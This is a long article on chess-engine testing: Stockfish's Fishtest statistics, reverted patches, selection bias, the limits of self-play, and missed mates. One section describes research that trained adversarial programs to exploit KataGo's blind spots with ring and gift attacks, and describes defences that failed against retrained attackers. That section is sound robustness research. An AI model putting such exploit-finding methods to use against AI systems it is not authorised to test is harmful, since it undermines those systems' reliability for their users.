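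All ten tests that removed a single patch passed. With all five patches removed, the engine won 1,079 of 7,829 games and lost 964, a gain of about 5 Elo, plus or minus 4. The maintainers reverted the patches on 31 January, and the progress match then gave a neutral result. VandeVondele announced that the test bounds would become stricter.

Removing the patches would have been very unlikely to pass all ten tests if the patches had been good. By the formula for an SPRT's pass rate, removing a patch worth 1 Elo has a 19% chance of passing one of these tests and a 3.5% chance of passing both. The chance that all ten tests pass is about one in 20 million for five such patches and about 13% for five worthless ones.

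In the forum post *Stockfish Reverts 5 Recent Patches*, Deberger (2020) wondered whether the reverts would overturn an assumption more than a decade old, that small independent improvements generally add up. Within days the developers also reverted a sixth patch, which was already part of Stockfish 11, and removed a seventh, added twelve days before that release, to simplify the code.

A developer posting as lucasart blamed "pervasive p-hacking", meaning that contributors keep testing variants until one passes by luck. He also thought people were passing off all sorts of changes as simplifications, but another member pointed out that the five patches had passed as improvements. According to lucasart, the new short test filtered out almost nothing. He also doubted the statistics, because recent tests had ended much sooner than he expected.

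Michel Van den Bergh, the mathematician who posts as Michel and devised normalized Elo, answered the last point. He wrote that anyone could check the statistical model by simulation, and linked to a program that does so. A simulation plays imaginary matches between engines whose true difference is known and counts how often each kind of patch passes. He explained that tests were short partly because Fishtest had changed the scale of its bounds and because most patches are at best neutral. The length of an SPRT also varies a great deal, and a few very long matches raise the average, so a typical match is shorter than average.

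His answer settles whether Fishtest calculates correctly, but it cannot settle whether contributors try too many variants or whether they test the same code that the maintainers later merge.

lucasart had a point about the short test. A worthless patch then had a 19% chance of passing it, compared with 5% today, and a 0.9% chance of passing both tests, compared with 0.06% today. By August 2020 the bounds were −0.5 and 1.5 for the short test and 0.25 and 1.75 for the long one (Vizvezdenec, 2020, *Dev Builds » 20200808-0635*). With these bounds, a worthless patch still had a 19% chance of passing the short test, but its chance of passing the long test fell from 5% to 2%.

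### Lucky patches

Some of the missing Elo never existed. In *Another testing question*, Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who worked on Komodo, imagined two identical copies of an engine that score 3020 and 3030 in a test purely by chance. The developer doesn't know they are identical and keeps the one that scored 3030, although its true rating is probably about 3025. A new version that is really 1 Elo stronger would then be expected to score 3026, so it would look weaker.

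Fishtest avoids this last problem because the current version plays new games in every match. But the published gain of an accepted patch still includes the luck that helped it pass. Van den Bergh told Blass that across all patches, including those that failed, Fishtest's estimates are as likely to be too high as too low. Among the patches that passed, they are more often too high than too low.

To correct an estimate, a developer needs to know how good patches usually are. Van den Bergh had worked this out for about 6,000 patches by finding the bell curve that best explained the spread of their measured results. The curve had a mean of −1.013 Elo and a standard deviation of 1.101, which implies that the average patch made Stockfish about 1 Elo weaker and that more than four in five did some harm.

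The patch "Dynamic complexity", for example, won 4,206 games and lost 3,986 in a long test of 32,588 games (Savard, 2020, *Dev Builds » 20200127-0805*). That is a gain of 2.3 Elo, with a standard error of about 1. The true values of patches also have a spread of about 1 Elo, so the match result and the general record of patches deserve roughly equal weight. The best estimate from the long test is therefore about 0.7 Elo, halfway between the −1 from the general record and the 2.3 from the match. The short test is some further evidence for the patch, though it measured a different speed of play.

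Among the other patches, the bonus for best moves gained 3.9 Elo in its long test, according to figures in *Dev Builds » 20200128-1528* (Demetz, 2020), and the history update gained 2.8, according to those in *Dev Builds » 20200123-1812* (Geschwentner, 2020). Adding 1.5 for the trapped rook brings the total for four of the five patches to 10.6 Elo, an average of 2.6. If Van den Bergh's curve still held, patches that passed the tests of January 2020 were really worth about 1.1 Elo on average.

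Selection distorts a long sum more than ordinary measurement error does, because random errors partly cancel while the upward bias from selection adds up. If each of 200 patches has a margin of error of 0.8 Elo, the margin of error for the total is only about 11 Elo. If selection makes each estimate half an Elo too high, the total is 100 Elo too high.

Over a few short matches, chance alone can keep gains from adding up. In *ELO calculations can be confusing*, Oliver Brausch reported that one version of the engine OliThink gained 8 Elo over its predecessor and the next gained another 12, yet the last of the three beat the first by only 8. The error margins were 8, 10 and 9 Elo, so chance could easily explain the missing 12. After 908 games of the final match, the lead had been 36. Andrew Grant, who wrote the engine Ethereal, advised Brausch to play the newest version directly against the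 oldest instead of adding up the steps, because counting only successful tests biases the sum.

Blass wanted Fishtest to play 40,000 extra games after each accepted patch, with the number fixed in advance, so that the published gain would be unbiased. Van den Bergh replied that measuring patches accurately had never been Fishtest's goal, and that the computers were better used to test more patches or to detect smaller gains. That is a sensible way to build a strong engine, but, as Blass saw, it leaves developers knowing less about which of their ideas worked.

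### Repeated attempts

A contributor with a new bonus for, say, an advanced knight has to choose its size. If 10 fails, perhaps 15 will pass, or 8, or 10 in the endgame only. Some of this is ordinary research, but if the idea is worthless, every variant is another chance to pass by luck. Under the bounds of January 2020, five tries gave a worthless idea a 64% chance of passing at least one short test and a 4.6% chance of passing both tests. Under today's bounds, those chances are 23% and 0.3%.

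Stockfish's FAQ calls the limit of four or five tries a good balance between exploring a change and giving lucky tries too much of a chance. The developers also ask contributors to check first whether somebody has already tested the same thing. The limit applies to each idea, though, and it is not always clear whether two tries count as the same idea.

Combining failed patches creates even more chances to pass a test by luck. Ten tweaks that narrowly failed can form 45 pairs, 120 groups of three and more than 1,000 combinations in all. Stockfish's rules therefore allow at most two patches in a combination, which the developers call a union. Both patches must be trivial, such as a changed number, and a patch that adds or removes a feature has to pass by itself.

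### One opening book

More games reduce the role of luck, but they don't help if a patch's gain depends on the openings used in the test. Suppose a patch improves the engine's play only in the pawn structures that the test's opening book produces most often. It would pass, and pass again if anybody repeated the test with the same book, but the gain would vanish with a book that led to other structures.

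Patches that suit the opening book used in testing are more likely to pass, so the accepted patches as a group are biased towards that book. Stockfish's FAQ lists this as one reason why a later match may disappoint, and its developers have found the effect several times when comparing books. For an individual patch, this effect is hard to tell from luck, since a retest with a different book gives a lower figure in both cases. Retesting with the original book would separate them, because only a lucky patch would do worse there too.

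### Patches tested apart and merged together

Blass instead suspected the practice of merging several patches on the same day, which maintainers often did. Contributors had tested each patch separately against the same older version. Each had beaten that version on its own, but nobody had tested the patches together.

Two patches that each improve an engine can make it worse when combined. Suppose Stockfish undervalues some feature by 10 points, and the harm equals the square of the error, or 100. One contributor adds 15 points in one part of the code, so Stockfish now overvalues the feature by 5 points and the harm falls to 25. Another contributor adds 15 points in another part, tests against the same old version, and gets the same result. With both patches, Stockfish overvalues the feature by 20 points and the harm is 400, four times what it was at the start.

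Something like this may have happened in November 2019. A contributor had tuned the table that gives a rook's value on each square, but had tested it against an old version of Stockfish that lacked recent changes to the tables for the other pieces. According to Nicolet (2019), in *Dev Builds » 20191106-1007*, the developers suspected unknown interactions between the tables and tested the merged patch against the previous version. The patch lost 15,347 games and won 15,047, a loss of about 1 Elo, and they reverted it. Contributors are now supposed to update their copy of the code before starting a patch.

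The removal tests allow a rough check of whether the five patches of January 2020 clashed in this way. Suppose the patches were good individually but clashed in pairs. Removing one patch would end its clashes with the other four. If the developers remove the patches one at a time and add up the results, they count every clash twice, once for each patch involved, but if they remove all five together, they count it once.

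Four of the patches had a combined measured gain of 10.6 Elo. If that gain was real, clashes between patches must have removed about 15.7 Elo to leave the engine 5.1 Elo weaker. The five separate removals should then have gained about 21 Elo in total (2 × 15.7 − 10.6). In the long tests they gained 5.3 Elo, about the same as the joint removal. Both totals have a margin of about 4 Elo, so some clashing is possible, but it seems more likely that most of the patches never added much strength.

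Van den Bergh's curve implies that only 3% or 4% of the patches that passed in January 2020 should have been harmful, so bad luck alone is unlikely to explain five bad patches within days of each other. But the developers chose this group because a match had gone badly, which made them more likely to find an unlucky run. The patches that month may also have been worse than the ones Van den Bergh had measured, perhaps because an easier short test encouraged people to keep trying. The published results don't settle the question.

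H. G. Muller, replying to Kaufman, thought that the effects of improvements were often highly additive. He also proposed a way to save games when testing change B before it is clear whether change A helps. The developer adds B to the versions with and without A, and splits the games equally between the two resulting versions. Every game then helps measure both changes, and the results also show whether B is worth less when A is present. Kaufman had occasionally tried this, but found that the number of versions quickly became unwieldy.

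### Strength lost through simplifications

Simplifications can lower the total even without bad luck, because their tests have looser bounds. A simplification that lowers strength by half a point of normalized Elo passes each of its two tests about 68% of the time and both about 46% of the time.

If contributors submitted 100 removals of that kind, about 46 would be accepted and the engine would lose 23 points, or roughly 11 points of ordinary Elo. That is almost a third of what Stockfish 15 gained over its predecessor. Removals that weaken the engine by about half a point do the most damage per submission, because smaller losses matter less and removals with larger losses are seldom accepted.

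Nobody knows how many such removals there are. Many simplifications probably don't weaken the engine, and some make it stronger. Simpler code may also make later improvements easier to find, and a match between the two versions wouldn't measure that benefit.

### Would a later match reveal a mistake?

For ordinary patches, today's two tests should accept very few harmful ones. Suppose the true values of patches still follow a bell curve with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, now measured in normalized Elo. About 84% of patches would then make the engine weaker, but about 0.9% of all patches would pass both tests, and only one in 300 of those would be harmful. Of 13,000 submissions, the number tested for Stockfish 15, about 117 would be accepted, and the chance that at least one of them is harmful would be at most 50%.

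Van den Bergh's estimate is in ordinary Elo and dates from 2019 or earlier, when Stockfish scored positions with hand-written rules. Converting it at the recent rate of about two points of normalized Elo to one point of ordinary Elo makes the harmful share even smaller. But the calculation leaves out simplifications, and it assumes that contributors test every patch in the same form, and alongside the same other changes, as when the maintainers merge it.

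Stockfish's developers share this confidence. They still play long matches against a fixed earlier release, called regression tests, but according to the FAQ these are meant to track the engine's progress, not to detect regressions. They would detect regressions poorly anyway, because the difference between two match results has an error of 2 to 3 Elo, several times the value of a typical patch. The mix of volunteers' processors can also shift the result, because the neural network runs much faster on some than on others.

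Even so, regression tests sometimes lead to a removal, as they did in 2020. In August 2025 one of them showed a loss in very slow games, so Geschwentner (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20250824-1730*, removed some recent terms that a contributor had tuned in fast games. The engine without them won 14,030 very slow games and lost 13,740. Nine months earlier, another patch had been only about a third of an Elo behind in its ordinary long test after more than 680,000 games. A contributor suggested an extra match for it, because changes to search depth can work differently when the engine has more time. The match showed a loss, and FauziAkram (2024), in *Dev Builds » 20241113-1909*, reverted the patch.

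### The wrong code

On 17 May 2026 the maintainers merged a simplification of a formula that helps decide how deeply the engine searches. FauziAkram (2026), in *Dev Builds » 20260517-1851*, cited the two required tests, both of which had passed. The long test took 307,728 games and ended with 72 more losses than wins, well within what the rules for simplifications allow.

The maintainers removed the patch two days later. Nurnberg (2026) explained in *Dev Builds » 20260519-1641* that the links in the submission led to tests of two different pieces of code. The version that went into Stockfish had passed the long test but not the short one. It was also a meaningful change to the engine rather than a simplification, so it should have had to meet the stricter bounds for improvements.

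The two matches took more than 418,000 games in total, and their results were valid for the code that had played them. The mistake was the claim that both results belonged to the same patch. More games could not have revealed this, so somebody had to open the two links and compare the code.

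## Does beating the previous version make an engine better against other opponents?

Both of a patch's matches are self-play, so even if they test the right code over plenty of games, a patch can pass them and still help only against Stockfish. Engine developers have argued for years about how much of a self-play gain carries over to other opponents. Most report that between half and all of it does, but a few have seen a change win in self-play and then do worse against everybody else. In Go, a program that had become superhuman by playing itself lost almost every game to an opponent that amateurs could beat.

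### Shared blind spots

Two versions of an engine that differ by one patch share nearly all their weaknesses. If neither handles attacks on the king well, neither will launch one, so neither loses points because of this weakness. In *testing question*, Kaufman asked other developers whether self-play was a reliable guide, and Dann Corbit replied with a hypothetical program that has poor king safety. Better pawn handling gains it 100 Elo against its old version, but much less against an engine that attacks its king.

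Self-play can also overstate how much a patch helps against other engines. Suppose the patched engine detects a certain threat one move earlier than before. The old version will miss the threat at that point, since the patch is the only difference between them, whereas another engine may already detect such threats that early.

Self-play occasionally understates a gain instead. *Issue with self play testing* (CRoberson, 2018) describes a change that made the engine Ares more aware of a certain kind of attack on the king. The new version gained 28 Elo over the old one by making attacks that the old one did not anticipate. The old version never made such attacks, so the match did not test whether the new one had also become better at defending against them. CRoberson thought the true gain might be twice as large. Another developer pointed out that other engines might anticipate the attacks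 better than the old version did, which would make the gain smaller. Both effects are plausible, and only games against other engines, which CRoberson did not report, could show which is larger.

### Three engines and one rating

An Elo rating assumes that strength is transitive: if A is stronger than B, and B is stronger than C, then A is stronger than C by an even wider margin. Rock-paper-scissors breaks this rule, and a set of engines could too.

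Suppose A scores 60% against B, B scores 60% against C, and C scores 60% against A. By the Elo formula, a score of 60% means a lead of 70 points. If C's rating is 0, B's should be 70 and A's 141, so A should score 69% against C, but it scores 40%. No set of ratings fits all three results, because the rating differences from A to B, B to C, and C back to A must add up to zero, and these add up to 211. A rating program given all the games would rate the three engines equal, and its prediction for every pairing would be off by ten percentage points.

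Self-play testing would accept every step around this circle. A developer who starts with C would replace it with B, then B with A, and then A with a patch that turns the engine back into C. Each match would show a gain of about 70 Elo, so the developer would record 211 Elo of progress over the three matches.

Researchers have looked for such cycles in real games. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) compares the set of possible strategies to a spinning top, where height represents ordinary strength and width represents how much rock-paper-scissors cycling occurs at that strength. Nine real games fitted this shape. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) reports the same shape in human games played on Lichess in 2020. Cycles were most common at middling ratings, where most of the players were, and became less common towards the top, which should reassure developers of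 very strong engines. But developers would most like to rule out cycles among successive versions of their own engine, and *JiangJun* (2023) describes one among successive self-play versions of a program for xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

In chess engine testing, such cycles seem to be rare. Uri Blass wrote that he did not know of any case in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A by statistically significant margins. He had wanted to extend a successful change to Stockfish's scoring of mobility further in the same direction, but Marco Costalba, who made the final decision, was worried about creating such a cycle.

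### What happened to the gains

Developers who have tested against both the previous version and other engines usually find that the gain is smaller against other engines. In Kaufman's thread, a developer posting as michiguel reported a gain of 40 Elo in 80,000 very fast self-play games and the same in 10,000 slower ones. Against seven other engines, with 1,000 games each, the gain was 20 Elo. It ranged from 4 to about 30 depending on the opponent, but a 1,000-game match has a margin of error of about 17 Elo, so the differences between opponents may be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the overall drop from 40 to 20.

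xr_a_y (2019), in *self test*, had a worse experience with the engine Minic. New scoring terms for threats on the next move, such as forks and undefended pieces, gained 40 Elo in 1,000 self-play games and seemed to lose 20 in a tournament of 5,000 games with other engines. The margins were about 20 points each, so the two results clearly disagree, and they came out the same when the developer repeated the whole experiment. They also suggest how a cycle could arise. An outside engine slightly weaker than the old Minic and slightly stronger than the new one would complete the circle, as the new Minic beats the old.

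Robert Hyatt also saw this when he added a scoring term to Crafty. The new version convincingly beat the one without the term, but did worse against his usual set of opponents. He said he had seen several such cases but gave no figures, and michiguel thought they were exceptions.

Martin Sedlak said he had only ever used self-play and typically got about half of the expected gain on CCRL, a public rating list. He always tested against his last released version rather than his latest one, so that small errors would not build up unnoticed from patch to patch. Fabian von der Warth, the author of FabChess, usually saw about the same gain against other engines as in self-play, though he had not tested extensively against them. In *Self testing vs Gauntlets*, the rating-list tester Graham Banks said he always expected about 70% of the gain that an engine's author claimed from self-testing.

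People have little reason to post about a gain that carries over as expected, so the alarming cases are probably rarer than they appear from these threads.

Testing against a single outside engine can be just as misleading. In the thread begun by Apostol, the developer of LittleThought had given the engine more knowledge about pinned pieces. In about 1,430 games against each opponent, before and after the change, its score rose from 10% to 15% against Twisted Logic and fell from 26% to 23% against Hermann. Tests against Twisted Logic alone would have made the change look like an improvement. The developer concluded that it had slowed the engine so much that the engine was worse overall.

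### Stockfish on outside lists

The Stockfish team used to state that its figures came from self-play. For example, it announced version 7 as about 60 Elo stronger than version 6 "in self play". More recent announcements give each release's gain over its predecessor as "up to" a number. Stockfish 17 was up to 46 Elo stronger than version 16, and version 18 was up to 46 Elo stronger than version 17.

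Computer Chess Index (2026), an independent rating list, has tested nearly every Stockfish release since version 8 at three speeds: 8, 60 and 144 seconds per game, plus a small increment per move. Pohl (2026), another independent tester, gives each engine 30 minutes in *VLTC Stockfish testing* and has each older release play 3,000 games against version 19.

| Versions | Announced gain | Index, 8 s | Index, 60 s | Index, 144 s | Pohl, 30 min |
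|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 15 | 36 | +52 | +49 | +36 | – |
| 16 to 17 | up to 46 | +7 | +10 | +17 | +35 |
| 17 to 17.1 | up to 20 | +2 | +10 | +8 | +11 |
| 17 to 18 | up to 46 | +31 | +10 | +27 | +29 |
| 18 to 19 | up to 44 | – | – | – | +30 |

The announced gain from version 16 to version 18 is up to 92 Elo. The index shows gains of 38, 20 and 44 Elo at its three speeds, and Pohl's matches show a gain of 64. The table does not show that self-play accounts for the whole difference.

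Pohl's matches are also self-play, since both players are versions of Stockfish, yet they show only about 70% of the announced gain. Something other than self-play, such as the longer games, must explain part of the shortfall. Pohl's figures for the older releases are accurate to about 8 points, so the gap between two of them is accurate to about 11. The index lists an older release above its successor in four places, by as much as 9 points, which suggests that its figures are at least that uncertain. Version 15 did better on the index than its developers had announced.

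Openings probably explain much of the rest. The index uses an older and more even opening book than Pohl and the Stockfish team do, so more of its games end in draws and its Elo differences are smaller.

The best evidence on self-play itself comes from Pohl (2026), *UHO-Top15 Engines Ratinglist*, a tournament with unbalanced openings. Each engine played 1,000 games against each of 15 opponents. A development version of Stockfish from January 2026, three weeks before the release of version 18, finished 22 Elo above version 17.1, with a margin of error of about 6. The announced gains over version 17 were up to 20 Elo for version 17.1 and up to 46 for version 18, which implies a difference of about 26. Nearly all of that gain carried over, although only one of the 15 opponents was another Stockfish. Because both announced figures are maximums, the agreement may be partly luck.

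When Pohl also rescored the same games by counting each pair as one win, draw or loss, the gap between the two versions of Stockfish grew from 22 points to 68. A gain in Elo therefore means little unless the tester says how the games began and how they were scored.

### Why Stockfish keeps playing itself

In *Stockfish testing*, Uski asked whether the developers had considered testing against Houdini, Rybka and other strong engines. Joona Kiiski, one of Stockfish's founders, replied that this would take many more games. In a direct match, every game compares the two versions. In a gauntlet, which is a series of matches against outside engines, the old and new versions must each play a full set of games, and the difference between their results contains the errors of both. If a direct match takes 10,000 games, a gauntlet with the same margin of error takes 40,000. Kiiski also found that a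 gain looks about twice as large in self-play as it does against other engines. Detecting the smaller gain in a gauntlet takes four times as many games again, or 160,000 in this example.

Kiiski and Tord Romstad both saw the exaggeration as an advantage. In *On engine testing again!*, Romstad wrote that it made tiny improvements easier to measure. Romstad said a single patch might occasionally fail against other engines, but the sum of many self-play improvements had so far always made Stockfish stronger against them too.

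Kiiski's experience seems to have changed. In Romstad's thread, when Rybka was the leading engine, he reported that changes to the search quite often won in self-play but did worse against other opponents. Changes to the scoring rarely showed this pattern, except perhaps those to king safety and passed pawns. He called self-play "a bit broken compass, but better than other options". By the time of Uski's thread, he could not recall a single patch that had succeeded in self-play and failed elsewhere. However, Stockfish's developers did not test individual patches against other engines, so few people would have noticed one.

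Strong engines also have few suitable opponents. Kaufman said that when he worked on Rybka, the team relied on self-play for 99% of its testing because no other program was close in strength. Don Dailey, his partner on Komodo, disliked using computer time on other people's programs, so he tested against stronger engines but gave them less time. This kept the games close while his own engine used most of the computer time.

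The strongest argument for self-play is that Stockfish keeps beating other engines, even if self-play gives the wrong result for some individual patches. When version 17 came out in 2024, Stockfish had just won the main league of the Top Chess Engine Championship for the ninth time in a row. The development version finished first in Pohl's tournament of January 2026 with a score of 67.9%. Stockfish 19 still leads the engine championships.

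H. G. Muller considered every match between engines a kind of self-test, or "incestuous testing", because most of them search in much the same way. Even a gauntlet would not remove this problem. He suggested that engines that seem to have improved enormously over the decades might have lost 500 Elo against an opponent that chooses its moves in an entirely different way. Muller was speculating about chess, but researchers went looking for such an opponent in Go.

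### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

KataGo is the strongest Go program with public code. Like AlphaGo Zero, it learned by playing itself, and at ordinary settings it is far stronger than any human. In theory, idealized self-play ends in a strategy that no opponent can exploit, because any weakness would lose games and training would remove it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this held for KataGo.

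The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It played against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from the games, and it learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but could not look inside it. The adversary would have learned little from losing every game, so it started against early, weak versions of KataGo. Each time it won often enough, it moved on to a later version or to one that searched more.

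The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules in use. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

So the researchers trained another adversary against the repaired version of KataGo. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring from outside and captured all of it. For most of the game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

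This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined about 4,096 positions per move, which is more than enough to make it superhuman. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

A score of 97.3% corresponds to an Elo lead of more than 600 points over KataGo, a superhuman program. Yet the adversary plays terrible Go and loses to amateurs whom KataGo beats. This is a cycle like the one among A, B and C, but far more lopsided. It also occurs near the top level of play, where the spinning-top model predicts few cycles. The two findings may be compatible, because studies of games between ordinary players would not include an opponent like this one.

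People can use the trick as well. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, learned it from the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, with which a professional would beat practically anyone. In ordinary play, KataGo is stronger than top professionals. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes a match that the world's strongest professional won 2–1 after receiving two stones and extra time to make the contest roughly even.

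David Wu, KataGo's main developer, offered an explanation for why self-play had not removed such a serious weakness, in the comments on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later work on the attacks. Rings of stones are rare in self-play, so the network has too few examples to learn from, and what it learns about ordinary groups does not carry over to them. Neither copy of KataGo could exploit a ring, so neither gained much by making or avoiding one, and the Ares match had the same gap.

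### Repairs that did not last

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the engine's self-play games from positions in which the attack was already under way. By May 2023 the original adversary had lost all 50 test games against a new network. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, and it won 47% of 400 games using a slightly different ring.

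Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). By then, KataGo had trained on many more ring positions. With further training, the old adversary raised its win rate from 0% to 92%, using 8% as much computing as the defence. An adversary won 56% of its games even against a May 2024 network that examined 65,536 positions per move.

Another adversary, called the gift attack, exploited a different weakness. It set up positions in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones as if it could then capture one back, but the rules forbade the recapture because it would have repeated an earlier position. This adversary won 91% of its games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. Wu found that changing the repetition rule made no difference to the network's predictions in these positions. The exact form of that rule does not matter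 in more than 99.9% of positions, and the network had apparently learned to ignore it.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues staged an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest adversary until it stopped improving, then the adversary trained against the new KataGo. KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary and all the earlier ones. But the last adversary still won 42% of its games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. A new adversary, trained outside the arms race, won 81% when KataGo examined 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. The defence made attacks harder, but every successful attack still used a ring.

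The third defence replaced the network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that this might be why it misjudged large rings. The researchers trained a program with a transformer, a type of network that can relate any two points on the board directly. It reached professional strength and won two of three games against professionals, but a retrained adversary beat it 78% of the time. The researchers now suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program gains little from exploring unusual positions when its only opponent is equally strong and plays the same way.

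Newer networks may resist these attacks better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On positions from 24 of the adversary's recorded games, the estimated chance of a successful attack fell from 70% to 24%. Both networks compared had learned from human games instead of self-play. The paper doesn't report training a new adversary against its network, and new adversaries had defeated each of the earlier repairs.

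KataGo switched to transformers for its self-play games in August 2026. The KataGo (2026) training site says that its ratings may be "mildly inflated due to only playing other KataGo nets", and that rating games use a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects. But networks that all learned from the same kind of games are unlikely to include an opponent that plays rings on purpose.

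### Leagues and attackers

The simplest remedy is to keep old opponents and add new ones. In the example of A, B and C, suppose the developer has reached A and now tests the patch that turns it back into C. The patched engine scores 60% against A alone. Against A, B and the original C, it scores 60%, 40% and 50%, an average of 50%, so the developer sees that nothing has improved. Chess developers can get much of this benefit with little extra testing by using self-play to choose patches and running a gauntlet before each release, as several do.

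A varied set of opponents only reveals weaknesses that one of them exploits. No ordinary Go program played for rings, so testing against a range of them would have missed the problem. DeepMind addressed this when training AlphaStar, a 2019 program that reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II. It used a league, a growing collection of players that included saved copies of earlier ones. The main players trained against the whole league and played more games against opponents that beat them. Other players, called exploiters, trained only to beat the current main players. Whenever an exploiter found a weakness, a copy of that exploiter joined the league, so the main players had to train against it too.

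The adversary that beat KataGo is an exploiter in this sense, and the nine-round arms race was a small league with one exploiter at a time. The arms race's failure suggests that an exploiter is not enough if it keeps finding variations of the same trick. The arms race also took a lot of computing, with the attacking side using 18 times as much as the defending side. Tseng and colleagues therefore want faster ways to produce many different attackers. They also suggest methods that aim directly at an unexploitable strategy, which have worked in poker and the board game Stratego.

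*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a search method that is faster for some purposes and doesn't train an attacker. It looks for situations in which a given program makes mistakes and keeps a varied collection of them, not just the worst one.

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists and that it is at least as bad as the attack shows. A failed attack proves much less, because a better attacker might succeed, as KataGo's developers found after each repair. The Go results don't show that Stockfish has a comparable weakness, and Wang and colleagues allowed that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues settled for measuring how much computing it takes to train a new opponent that wins. Stockfish's self-play matches don't measure this, because neither version is trained to exploit the other's weaknesses.

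## What can get worse while the engine wins more games?

In the summer of 2021, two patches nearly halved the number of forced checkmates that Stockfish could find, but its match results hardly changed.

A match records only a win, draw or loss for each game. An engine that mates in 30 moves scores the same as one that takes 130. The evaluations an engine displays during play don't affect the score either, although people who study chess with engines rely on them.

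Rare positions hardly affect the score. Suppose a simplification introduces a flaw that loses the engine half a point in one game out of 1,000, or about 0.35 Elo. The simplification would still have a 29% chance of passing both of its non-regression tests, which are looser because the change only needs to do no harm. If the flaw loses half a point in one game out of 10,000, the chance rises to 78%, almost the same as the 81% for a harmless simplification. A flaw that appears only when the engine is already winning easily may lose no points.

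The wider problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical relationship tends to break down once a central bank tries to use it for control. In the popular version, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Engines that won more games also tended to find more mates and give more useful analysis, so playing strength was a fair guide to those abilities. But developers who select thousands of patches by match score will also accept some that gain a tiny number of points and weaken an ability nobody measured. The law applies only partly here, because winning games is itself one of the developers' goals.

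Some of these problems are defects in play that cost points in at least a few games, while others matter only to people who use the engine for analysis. Match results may not reveal either kind. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251130-2058* (2025) records a fix for a fault that could leave Stockfish stuck during a search. Yet the fixed engine won only 118 more games than it lost in 126,368 fast games, and 121 more in 114,786 slow ones, margins small enough to be due to chance.

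### Missed mates

The 2021 patches loosened the limits on futility pruning, in which the engine skips a quiet move if the position's score plus a safety margin is still too low to matter. Most such moves are useless, but a quiet move in a position that looks bad occasionally starts a forced mate. Chess Programming Wiki's *Futility Pruning* warns that engines should not prune this way when the scores they are comparing are close to the value of a mate, because they would miss certain checkmates.

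Stockfish had limited futility pruning both by depth and by a margin that depended on depth. One of the patches, described in Next Chess Move's *Remove futility pruning depth limit*, removed the depth limit because having both made little sense. The patched engine won 9,100 fast games, lost 9,097 and drew almost 98,000. In 43,304 slow games, it won 1,282 and lost 1,231.

Joost VandeVondele, the maintainer who had reverted the five patches of January 2020, reverted both pruning patches on 5 August 2021. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210805-1441* (2021) lists how many mates successive versions found in a large set of problems when limited to a million positions per problem. Version 6 found 2,091, version 12 found 2,563, and version 14 found 2,427. The code with the two patches found 1,246, and reverting them raised the count to 2,467.

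An engine can miss many mates without losing games because most forced mates arise when one side is already far ahead. If it overlooks a mate in 15, it usually plays another winning move and finds a shorter mate later. But it has still failed a user who wanted to know whether the position contains a forced mate.

VandeVondele has since corrected the set of problems and removed the illegal positions. *Track the evolution of Stockfish mate finding effectiveness*, which he wrote under the name vondele, describes the new suite of 6,554 problems, from mate in 1 to mate in 126. The standard limit is still a million positions per problem. A script counts how many mates the engine finds and how many are "best mates", which are as short as the shortest known solution.

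This suite led to another revert in August 2025. Michael Chaly, a regular Stockfish contributor, had simplified ProbCut, a shortcut that abandons a branch when a quick search of captures suggests that the opponent would never allow it. The simplified engine was, if anything, slightly stronger. It won 35,189 and lost 35,079 of 136,160 fast games, and won 20,652 and lost 20,492 of 80,022 slow ones, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250824-1758* (2025).

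The maintainers merged the simplification on 24 August and removed it six days later. According to the message in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250830-1306* (2025), it "unfortunately hurts mate finding efficiency". The developers also left a comment in the code so that nobody would propose the same simplification again without knowing about the problem.

Developers reintroduced the simplification a week later. Another patch had changed the engine by then, and with that patch in place the simplification no longer reduced the number of mates the engine found. It passed a new long test with 203 more wins than losses in 37,608 games, and the engine found 3,490 mates, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250906-0555* (2025). The harm had depended on the rest of the code, as a patch's gain in strength can.

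### A slow decline

Smaller losses can add up even when no single patch looks responsible. The following counts come from commit messages between September 2025 and August 2026, all for the same 6,554 problems with a million positions each.

| Version of the code | Mates found | Best mates |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025, with the ProbCut change restored | 3,490 | 2,429 |
| Mid-October 2025 | 3,337 | 2,407 |
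| The same code with the mate patch of 1 November | 3,437 | 2,438 |
| May 2026 | 3,040 | 2,224 |
| Early August 2026 | 3,098 | 2,150 |
| With the patch of 10 August | 3,155 | 2,205 |
| Just before the patch of 24 August | 3,202 | 2,263 |
| With the patch of 24 August | 3,700 | 2,457 |

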